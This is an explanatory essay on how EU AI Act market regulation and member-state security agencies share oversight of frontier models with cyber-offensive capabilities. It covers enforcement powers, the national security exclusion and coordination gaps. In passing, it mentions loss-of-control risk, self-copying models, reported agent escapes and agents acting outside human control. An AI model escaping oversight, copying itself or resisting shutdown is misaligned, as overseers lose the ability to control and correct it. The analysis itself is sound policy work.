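# How EU AI regulation and security policy divide responsibility for the risks of frontier models

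## Two systems for the same models

The European Union regulates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time, as products on its market. Its member states are responsible for national security. A model that can find and exploit software flaws falls under both product regulation and national security. Banks, hospitals and software firms buy access to such a model to find and fix flaws in their own code, but a criminal group with the same access can use it to break into their systems. EU law makes the company that sells the model responsible for reducing that danger. Security agencies in the 27 member states also have to prepare for it, and some would like to use the model themselves.

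The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promotes AI as a way to repair Europe's software and warns that attackers could soon use the same capabilities against critical infrastructure. People disagree about who should take the lead on these risks. Some want the Commission to do it through the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Some want to leave the security questions to national governments, outside that law. Others want to rely on AI security institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced models and advise government but usually have no power to impose fines or bans.

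### The models as products

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is internal market law. It sets one body of rules for selling AI anywhere in the Union. Jugel's *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a set of slides from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models), places it among the EU's "classic" internal market rules, as product safety legislation. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and they give it broad power over the single market but none to direct national security. The Act therefore addresses security risks through market regulation, meaning duties, supervision and penalties for the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

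Most of the Act concerns AI systems and sorts them by use. It imposes heavy duties on software that scores exams or sifts job applications, and none on spam filters. That scheme had no obvious place for a model with thousands of possible uses. As Carey recounts in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), legislators added general-purpose models as a separate category after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk.

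The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the model. Under this wording, public security is part of the regulator's responsibility, but none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers public security or national security. The term "public security" appears again only in the definitions of law enforcement, as something that police forces protect.

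The European Commission's *Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, gives examples of these risks. They include help with designing or acquiring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves. The list also includes disinformation and discriminatory bias, but much of it covers risks that a defence ministry might also list.

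A model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law also uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). A provider may argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission may also change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments to the Act.

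The numerical threshold is fixed, but the definition behind it changes as models advance. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. The European Commission likewise describes systemic risk as large-scale harm from the state-of-the-art models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. The independent experts who drafted the EU's safety code for these models wanted the duties to follow the frontier closely. In the statement that opens AI Act Documents' *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers, and that estimates pointed to hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. They wrote that the Commission should make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

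This is sensible advice for a regulator with few staff, but it suits a security agency less well, because an attacker can use any model that is good enough. The European Commission notes in the Action Plan that open-source models are narrowing the gap and that criminals will find frontier-level capabilities easier to obtain. If the Commission confined the duties to frontier models, a model could drop out of the regulator's oversight and still be able to find a flaw in a hospital's network.

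Under the Act, a model in this category is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. AI Act Documents' *Article 55* sets out four duties for its provider, in addition to those that apply to all general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, if necessary by imposing fines or taking a model off the market.

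Article 3 defines a serious incident by its outcome, which excludes near misses. The outcome must be a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to the malfunction of an AI *system*, but the duty in Article 55 falls on the provider of a *model*. This is one of several places where the Act's rules for systems and its rules for models do not quite match.

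### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework for managing these risks, which it must confirm at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. For each model, it then identifies and analyses the systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its results and its reasons for releasing the model.

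The Code leaves providers some freedom in drawing up their list of risks, but four items are always on it, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes them roughly as follows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where a model makes attacks with such weapons easier or more damaging;
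- cyber offence, where a model enables advanced attacks, especially on critical infrastructure;
- loss of control, where people can no longer modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, where a model deceives or persuades populations or decision-makers on a scale that could undermine democracy or fundamental rights.

The same overview gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After becoming aware of an incident, a signatory has two days to report a disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough for the reporting period to begin.

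The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A provider that does not sign must still fulfil the duties in Article 55 and show by other means that it does so.

Carey argues that "systemic risk" stands in for the legislators' uncertainty about what these models might do, and that the Act leaves private companies to decide what the term means in practice. The four fixed risks partly answer this objection, since no signatory can exclude cyber offence, for example. The objection is stronger on acceptable risk, because signatories write and justify their own criteria for it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers, at least one of them not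 yet reached, and signatories must apply them with suitable safety margins. But each company still defines the tiers and decides how much risk it will accept.

Jugel also finds a gap between models and systems within market regulation itself, even before security agencies are involved. According to him, the AI Office supervises the rules for models and national market surveillance authorities supervise those for AI systems, with an exception for companies that build a system on their own model. A danger that arises only when a customer connects a model to other software may therefore fall outside the duties on the model without making the product "high-risk" under the Act.

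### The bodies responsible for security

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission has no intelligence service and cannot tell a national one what to investigate. In line with this, the AI Act has a national security exclusion, under which it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

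Security agencies do quite different kinds of work. Intelligence services, such as Germany's BND and France's DGSE, collect secret information about foreign states, terrorists and other threats, and report to their governments. Defence ministries and armed forces plan for conflict. For all of these bodies, a model that finds software flaws is a threat if an adversary has it, but they could possibly use one themselves. They publish little of what they learn.

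Cybersecurity agencies have a more protective and more visible job. The main examples are Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which comes under the interior ministry, and France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), which sits within the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. They publish warnings about vulnerabilities, certify products, help the victims of attacks and supervise the security of important operators. Some of this work falls under EU law. The NIS2 Directive, which covers 18 sectors from energy to postal services, requires member states to ensure that operators manage their cyber risks. An agency like the BSI can therefore be applying EU law when it supervises a power company and serving national security when it protects classified government networks, so the treaty's division between the two falls within a single agency.

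The EU also has its own bodies in this field, but they play supporting roles and none of them commands a national agency. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, issues guidance and runs a European database of vulnerabilities. CERT-EU helps EU institutions defend their networks, and Europol assists national police forces.

The role of EU bodies in frontier AI is growing. In the Action Plan, the European Commission assigned ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service, to build a secure platform where public authorities and operators can test AI for cyber defence. They are to work with CERT-EU, Europol and other bodies. The Commission also announced a working group with member states, ENISA and the European Defence Agency on the risks of using frontier models in defence and in systems with both civil and military uses. The group brings the Commission close to matters of national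 security, though as a convener with no new powers of command.

### Where the systems can fail to meet

Two sets of institutions with different jobs can oversee the same model well. Problems start when there is a coordination gap, which can take three forms. In the first, nobody acts on a risk, because each body thinks it is another's responsibility or lacks the power to deal with it. In the second, two bodies act inconsistently, so that one undoes or contradicts what the other has done. In the third, a body that could act lacks information that another body has.

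| | Market regulation under the AI Act | National security and cybersecurity bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they address | Providers that place models on the EU market | Attackers, hostile states and likely victims; cybersecurity agencies also address operators of important services |
| When they act | Mainly as a provider prepares to bring a model to market, and afterwards | From the first sign of a threat, whatever the model's commercial status |
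| What evidence they need | Documented evaluations and reports that can support a legal decision | A judgement of likelihood, often from secret sources, that justifies a warning or a defence |
| How open they are | Public rules and reasoned decisions, with protection for trade secrets | Secrecy by default in intelligence and defence; public warnings from cybersecurity agencies |
| What they can compel | Information, access to a model, safeguards, withdrawal from the market, fines | Security measures by operators; as a rule, no change to a model or withdrawal of it |

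A company outside the EU might discover, while still testing a model internally, that the model can disable a power grid's control systems. The AI Office deals with providers that sell in Europe, and at this stage it may have received only a notice that the model exists. A cybersecurity agency deals with the grid operators, who have never heard of the model. An intelligence service looks for hostile intent, which is absent here. Each body could be doing its job properly and the grid would still be unprepared. How far the Act reaches models at this stage is legally contested, but a favourable reading of one article would remove only part of the difficulty, which arises from whom each body deals with and when.

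The difference in evidence is more likely to lead to inconsistent action. Suppose an intelligence service concludes from an intercepted conversation, with moderate confidence, that a criminal group has found a way round a model's safeguards. Its government may quietly bar the model from ministries the same week. The AI Office has to justify any measure to the provider, which can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. An intercept that nobody may show to a judge is of little use there, so the model stays on sale. Both decisions may be correct by the standards of those who made them, but a hospital considering whether to buy the model faces conflicting decisions from two public authorities.

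Tests can diverge for a similar reason. The European Commission notes in the Action Plan that cyber defence tests measure how well a model performs a security task, that evaluations for compliance with the AI Act assess the model's risks and the strength of its safeguards, and that the two need different skills and resources. A model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities could do well in the first and cause alarm in the second. The two systems already conflict over access. Under the Code, a provider can reduce risk by releasing a model in stages, starting with a few vetted users. The Commission accepts in the Action Plan that safety may justify such limits, but complains that providers' criteria are often opaque and may keep European authorities and infrastructure operators from using the models in time to protect themselves. A provider could therefore face a regulator that wants tighter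 release and a cyber agency that wants early access.

Secrecy mainly stops knowledge from passing between the regulatory and security systems, in either direction. Samwald and colleagues propose that a provider inform its risk analysis with web searches, literature reviews, market analyses and databases of past incidents. The provider may also receive relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel or outside initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed. But there is no obvious way for a secret service to contribute what it knows about who is trying to misuse the model. According to the European Commission's filing guidance, providers send the AI Office notifications, incident reports, frameworks and Model Reports. Some of this would interest a national agency that is deciding which systems to patch first, but the Act's confidentiality rules cover what providers hand over under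 Article 55, including trade secrets. The AI Office may not see everything either, because providers may redact a Model Report where national security legislation requires it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The last two rows of the table together show that the bodies with the best knowledge of threats generally cannot order a provider to do anything about its model, while the body that can may lack that knowledge. The Code gives governments a small opening, since a signatory's framework has to describe whether, and by what process, government input influences its decision to go ahead with a model. But the company writes that description, and it could describe a process in which governments have no say.

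None of this proves that gaps are common, and some overlap is useful because two bodies that examine a model separately may catch different faults. Responsibility for many other products is divided in a similar way. A regulator recalls cars with faulty brakes, the police pursue criminals who use cars, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. Dividing responsibility is harder for a model with strong cyber capabilities, because attackers want the same capability that customers pay for. The regulator and the security agency both need to know what the model can do, at about the same time.

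## The case for leading with the AI Act

People who want the regulator to lead start from the fact that, as a rule, only the Commission can order a provider to change a frontier model or stop selling it. Many other European bodies can study a model or warn people about it. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI developers believe their models could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, responded that the EU had already legislated for this scenario in the AI Act, according to Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți”*. A Commission spokesperson made the same point.

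A binding law also covers companies that decline to volunteer, such as Meta, which did not sign the Code of Practice. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that the Commission's powers extend to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. In late August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that the requests covered subjects from copyright to cybersecurity.

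Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down together. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that he thought regulation covering every American frontier company would be the most effective way to do this, and that companies should coordinate voluntarily in the meantime because laws take time to pass. He was talking about American law, so his view is not an endorsement of the AI Act. However, the EU has already been through the process of passing a law and has one in force.

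Supporters also argue that Europe should not rely on arrangements that another government can end. In June 2026 the US administration restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for users outside the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the decision as proof that foreign governments can and will cut Europeans off from a service. A European body that tests models by agreement with an American company could lose its access in the same way. The Commission's powers come from EU law, which no foreign government can repeal.

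The American decision also exposes a weakness in this argument, because the Commission's power over a company depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. If Washington stops a provider from offering a model to Europeans, the Commission has nothing to take off the market, but a criminal with a stolen account can still use the model against a European hospital. The provider will probably still sell other products in the EU, so the Commission will have some influence, but less than it has over a model that Europeans are buying.

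### From questions to fines

The Act gives these powers to the Commission rather than to 27 national authorities to make the best use of expertise at EU level, as the European Commission's *Recital 162* explains. They have been in force since 2 August 2026 and roughly increase in severity, although the Commission does not have to use each one in turn. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

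*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request information from a provider without suspecting a breach. The Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act requires the provider to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand, as it may before the next two steps.

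The second step is to examine the model itself, which *Article 92* of the AI Act allows on two grounds. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at Union level. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or by other means, including source code.

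The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows it to seek much more access to a model than customers get through an ordinary API. A body that tests models by consent gets only the access the company offers. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. It can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can require the provider to turn off logging so that the company cannot watch which tests the evaluators run.

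At the third step the Commission can "request" measures under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a mild word for a demand that carries a fine if the provider ignores it. All such requests must be "necessary and appropriate". There are three kinds:

- The Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU.
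- It may ask for measures to mitigate a risk, if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the Union as a whole.
- It may ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article attaches no further condition to this.

The list is oddly drafted. The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, so the Commission has to evaluate a model before it can require better safeguards under the second. Yet on the wording alone, it could request the model's withdrawal without any evaluation. A court might well read further limits into "necessary and appropriate", and a cautious Commission would probably want test results before requesting withdrawal. The provider can also avoid an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue, which the Commission may make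 binding while declaring that it has no further grounds for action.

Withdrawal also has practical limits. Providers of models with systemic risk cannot escape their duties by releasing the models under an open licence, as Arab48 points out, but nobody can recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Removing a model from the EU market also does not stop an attacker elsewhere from using it against European targets. The threat of withdrawal is mainly useful as pressure on the provider to fix the model, which would help people everywhere.

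The last step is a fine from the European Commission, which *Article 101* caps at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it intentionally or negligently infringed the Act or obstructed the earlier steps by misleading the Commission, ignoring its questions, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

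Fines do not compensate people harmed by a model. According to Boursorama, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, regret that the EU gave up plans to make AI providers liable for damage. They support regulation but think the Act has gaps.

By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly taken only the first step. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of how it enforces the Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported plans for formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission can choose whether to use each power on the ladder. Bloomberg adds that formal proceedings could worsen tensions with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using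 its technology laws to target American companies. A change of government abroad can make the Commission more reluctant to enforce the AI Act, even though it cannot repeal the Act.

### The scientific panel's alert

The European Commission's scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under *Article 90* of the AI Act. The panel, which the Commission says has 60 independent experts, can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic risk category but nobody has yet placed it there.

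An alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the voting rule, which requires at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to investigate once it has informed the Board, but it does not have to.

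This procedure is useful for security because its threshold is low. The experts need a reason to suspect a risk, but they don't have to show that a company has broken a rule. The first ground also covers any general-purpose model, so the panel could alert the AI Office to one that is well behind the frontier but still good at finding flaws in hospital software. It is less certain what the Office could do next. Under Article 92, it can investigate systemic risk only in models in the systemic risk category, so the Commission might first have to designate the model.

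### The open letter and the providers' own word

In November 2026 three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. The organisations asked these leaders to make sure the Commission uses its powers in full. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter. The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

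The letter calls 2026 a turning point for systemic risk. It argues that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, now have dangerous cyberattack capabilities, and that AI systems outside human control have attacked European IT systems. The signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests for information by using its full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. They argue that meeting their demands would benefit European companies.

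The letter also concedes a weakness in the case for the regulator. It says the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and it calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about computation and evaluation results. The whole system relies on such declarations, from the provider's own count of its training computation to the Model Report it writes for the AI Office.

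Fines for misleading information discourage companies from lying in such a report. They do less about a company that is honestly mistaken, and a duty to report cannot make a provider disclose information it does not have. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because AI companies do not always know what their own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are doing. ECO reports that she also admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

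Article 92 gives the Commission the right to run its own checks, but how useful that right is depends on the Commission's staff and equipment. The AI Office may use the first ground, checking compliance, if the provider's information is insufficient, but a report can look complete and still be wrong. The second ground, investigating systemic risk, avoids this problem because it does not depend on any defect in the paperwork.

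### Acting before a breach

The main objection to putting a regulator in charge is that regulators act on documented breaches of duty, while a security threat may call for action before anyone can show a breach. Suppose a provider has tested its model well, added sensible safeguards and reported everything to the AI Office. Three months later, criminals get round the safeguards and use the model to break into water utilities. The provider has broken no rule, but a security agency would want the model restricted the same day.

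The Commission's fastest formal power does depend on a breach. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that on a first look the provider appears to have broken the law. It might not be able to make that finding in the water utility case.

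But the objection is wrong as a description of the whole Act. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk even when it suspects no breach, and Article 93 then lets the Commission require mitigation based on the findings. A provider that had followed every rule could still have to strengthen its safeguards, and it would risk a fine only if it intentionally or negligently failed to do so.

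The objection still holds on speed. To require mitigation without a breach, the AI Office has to consult the Board, obtain access, run its tests and find enough evidence for a serious and substantiated concern. The articles set no timetable for these steps, which could easily take weeks. The Commission could try to save time by requesting the model's withdrawal immediately, since Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation first. But if the provider refused, the Commission could only begin the slower process that leads to a fine, unless it also had grounds for interim measures.

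Supporters of the Act can answer that such grounds will often exist. Article 55 obliges providers to mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's use. A provider that learns its safeguards have failed and does nothing is probably in breach from then on, so the Commission could order interim measures. An order may also be unnecessary if the provider takes the problem seriously and restricts the model itself.

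The remaining case is a provider that honestly disagrees that there is a danger. The Commission can show the provider results from its own tests and insist that it act, but its legal power is of little use if the evidence comes from a secret intercept that nobody may show to a judge.

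## The case for keeping national security outside the Act

Governments can act on secret evidence that a regulator could not use in court, and they have reasons not to share it with Brussels. This helps explain why the member states wanted to keep national security outside the AI Act. The EU treaties also support this position. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, national security is each member state's own responsibility, while the Act rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection.

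artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, from the Act's preamble, gives the official reasons for the exclusion. On military uses, it adds to the treaty argument that public international law is a more appropriate framework for lethal force. On national security, it refers to the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work and to the national rules that already govern it. The recital does not spell out these needs, but secrecy and speed are the obvious ones. An intelligence service that uses a model to look for flaws in a foreign army's software will not want to describe that work in documents that EU officials can request. It may also need to use a new tool within days, before anyone could complete the paperwork that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

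These are good reasons to leave a state's own secret use of AI outside the Act. They are much weaker reasons to stop the Commission from overseeing a model that a company sells to everyone, and the text of the Act mostly follows that distinction.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

The exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the AI Act and has three parts. First, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect the member states' competences on national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. Second, it does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them, modified or not, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Third, it does not apply to systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. This would cover a French intelligence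 service reading an analysis from an American system that nobody offers in Europe.

In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission infers from this wording that the exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who uses it. On that reading, a defence ministry probably gets no exemption for software that sorts applications for canteen jobs, while a private contractor gets one if it gathers intelligence for the state. Under the guidelines, the Act also covers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's border agency.

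The scope of the exclusion depends mostly on the word "exclusively", and recital 24 explains how to apply it when purposes mix or change. If a company offers a system for both national security and police work, the system is within the Act and the company should make it comply. If a system built for an intelligence service later serves a civilian, humanitarian or police purpose, it comes within the Act, even if the new use is temporary. The organisation that uses it for the new purpose must then make it comply, unless it already does. The European Commission adds that someone must verify this before the new use begins.

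Applying the Act could be awkward in an emergency. If an intelligence service lent a hospital its AI tool for finding software flaws during a wave of cyberattacks, the hospital would become responsible for meeting any requirements the Act sets for the tool, even though it knows less about the tool's design than the service does.

An intelligence service can also use an ordinary commercial system for its work. That use falls outside the Act, but the company that sells the system must still meet its duties under the Act for its other customers.

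All of this concerns AI systems, but the duties on systemic risk apply to models. The second part of the exclusion, which contains the word "exclusively", does not mention models. The legislators could easily have included them, as they did in the same article's research exemption, which covers "AI systems or AI models". The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not add them either. On a literal reading, the exclusion never frees a provider from its duties on models. The best answer to this reading is the first part of the exclusion, which protects the member states' competences from the whole Act.

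### One model, three customers

Suppose a company sells the public a model in the systemic risk category that is very good at finding software flaws. All the duties in Article 55 apply. If an intelligence officer takes out an ordinary subscription, the officer's use is outside the Act, but the company's duties stay the same. Lawyers might still disagree about whether the company must report a serious incident that the officer causes. The reporting duty has no exception for such an incident, but a government could argue that a report to the AI Office would expose a secret operation.

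The company then supplies the model to a police force as part of an investigation system. The company's duties for the model stay the same, but further rules apply to the system. The Act bans software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for certain purposes such as searching for victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Authorities have been able to enforce these bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, found that none had announced any action. Many other police uses are high-risk, and the duties for those apply from 2 December 2027, according to Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*.

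The difficult cases involve counter-terrorism. The European Commission treats all law enforcement as within the Act, including police work against threats to public security. But the EU Court of Justice counts terrorism among the threats to national security. A government could therefore argue that its counter-terrorism police are doing national security work, and only the Court can settle that question authoritatively.

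Finally, the company adapts the model for a single intelligence service, so that it no longer refuses to write attack code. A system that the service uses exclusively for national security is outside the Act, even if a private company built it. The company still has all its duties for the public version of the model. It is less clear whether it also has duties for the adapted version. If that version counts as a separate model, then under a literal reading of Article 2(3) the company would have to evaluate it and report serious incidents inside the service to the AI Office.

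The member states would reply that such reports interfere with their competence over national security. That objection seems right for incident reports, which could reveal what the service was doing. It is less convincing for a safety test that the company runs on its own premises before delivery, because the test reveals nothing about an operation.

The dispute matters most when a model has no public version. A company might develop a powerful model under contract for one intelligence service and sell it to nobody else. If the exclusion covers models, the AI Office might never learn that this model exists. If the service develops the model itself and keeps it, the Act does not apply under any reading, because Article 2 covers only those who place general-purpose models on the market. Yet a criminal group that stole either model could do as much damage to a European hospital as it could with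 a stolen commercial model.

### How the exclusion entered the law

The draft Act that civil society groups were examining in March 2022 excluded "military purposes". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether this exclusion covered military activities such as peacekeeping, conflict prevention, post-conflict stabilisation and support for other countries against terrorism when they involved no lethal force.

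The final text is wider and also names defence and national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces the wording to a dispute over surveillance. In 2020 the Court of Justice limited the member states' freedom to use telecoms companies for national security purposes. The following year the member states tried to add a broad exception to the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of communications. The exception covered private companies as well as public authorities. Almost the same wording entered the AI Act in the final stages of the trilogue, the closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

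Governments secured a similar exception in the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In both cases, they wanted to keep state surveillance outside the new rules. Lawmakers added general-purpose models to the AI Act late, which may be why nobody adapted the exclusion to them.

### The limits set by the Court of Justice

The 2020 judgments, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, arose from cases in Britain, France and Belgium. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the EU, national laws there required telecoms companies to pass on or store data about their users' communications and locations, in some cases for all users. The Court held that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications applied to such laws, and that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that it adopted a measure to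 protect national security.

The Court distinguished between what a state does itself and what it makes companies do. According to *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, EU law does not cover an intelligence service that acts alone, but it does cover a telecoms company, even when the company acts for national security purposes. The article adds that the distinction is hard to apply once other kinds of company become involved in surveillance. An AI company that adapts a model for an intelligence service would be one such company.

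Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) may contradict these judgments, because it exempts private companies that work for the state. On this view, the case law ranks equally with the treaties and overrides the Act, so a court could bring these companies back within the Act's scope.

The argument may be too broad. In 2020 the Court was interpreting a directive that already regulated telecoms companies, and it refused to let governments exempt those companies. With the AI Act, the legislators themselves chose the scope of a new law. The treaties limit what the EU may regulate, but they do not generally oblige it to regulate everything within those limits. If the Court accepted this, the contractor would remain exempt from the AI Act but would still have to follow other EU laws, such as data protection law.

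*La Quadrature du Net* also defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's political, economic or social structures. The European Commission's guidelines cite later judgments in which the Court held that national security does not cover road safety or the organisation of the courts.

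Public security is harder to separate from national security because, as Vogiatzoglou points out, EU legislation describes it in very similar terms, as protection against serious threats to institutions, essential services and the survival of the population. The Court distinguishes a threat to national security by its nature, seriousness and specific circumstances from the general and permanent risk of disturbances, even serious ones. Vogiatzoglou takes this to mean that a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable. A company cannot easily apply this test to a product before putting it on sale, whereas a judge can apply it to a particular plot after the event.

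### Cyberattacks and terrorism

EU law already regulates cyberattacks and terrorism, which can threaten both national and public security. A power company, for example, must manage its cyber risks under EU rules. If criminals attack it, the police investigate as a law enforcement matter, and an intelligence service may try to find out, for national security purposes, whether a foreign state ordered the attack. If the attackers used a frontier model, its provider also has duties. Responsibility for a single attack can therefore be shared among all of them.

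The exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on what a government uses a system for. A model's danger to national security does not exclude it from the Act, whose own examples of systemic risk include cyberattacks and help with weapons. A provider that skipped its cyber evaluations could not defend itself by pointing out that hostile states might use the model. This weakens the broadest version of the member states' case, which is that cyber and weapons risks are matters of national security and therefore outside the AI Office's responsibility.

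The member states have a better case for keeping the response to a threat outside the Act. A government that learns of a planned attack has to decide whether to watch the attackers, arrest them or disrupt their servers, and the Act gives the AI Office no part in that decision.

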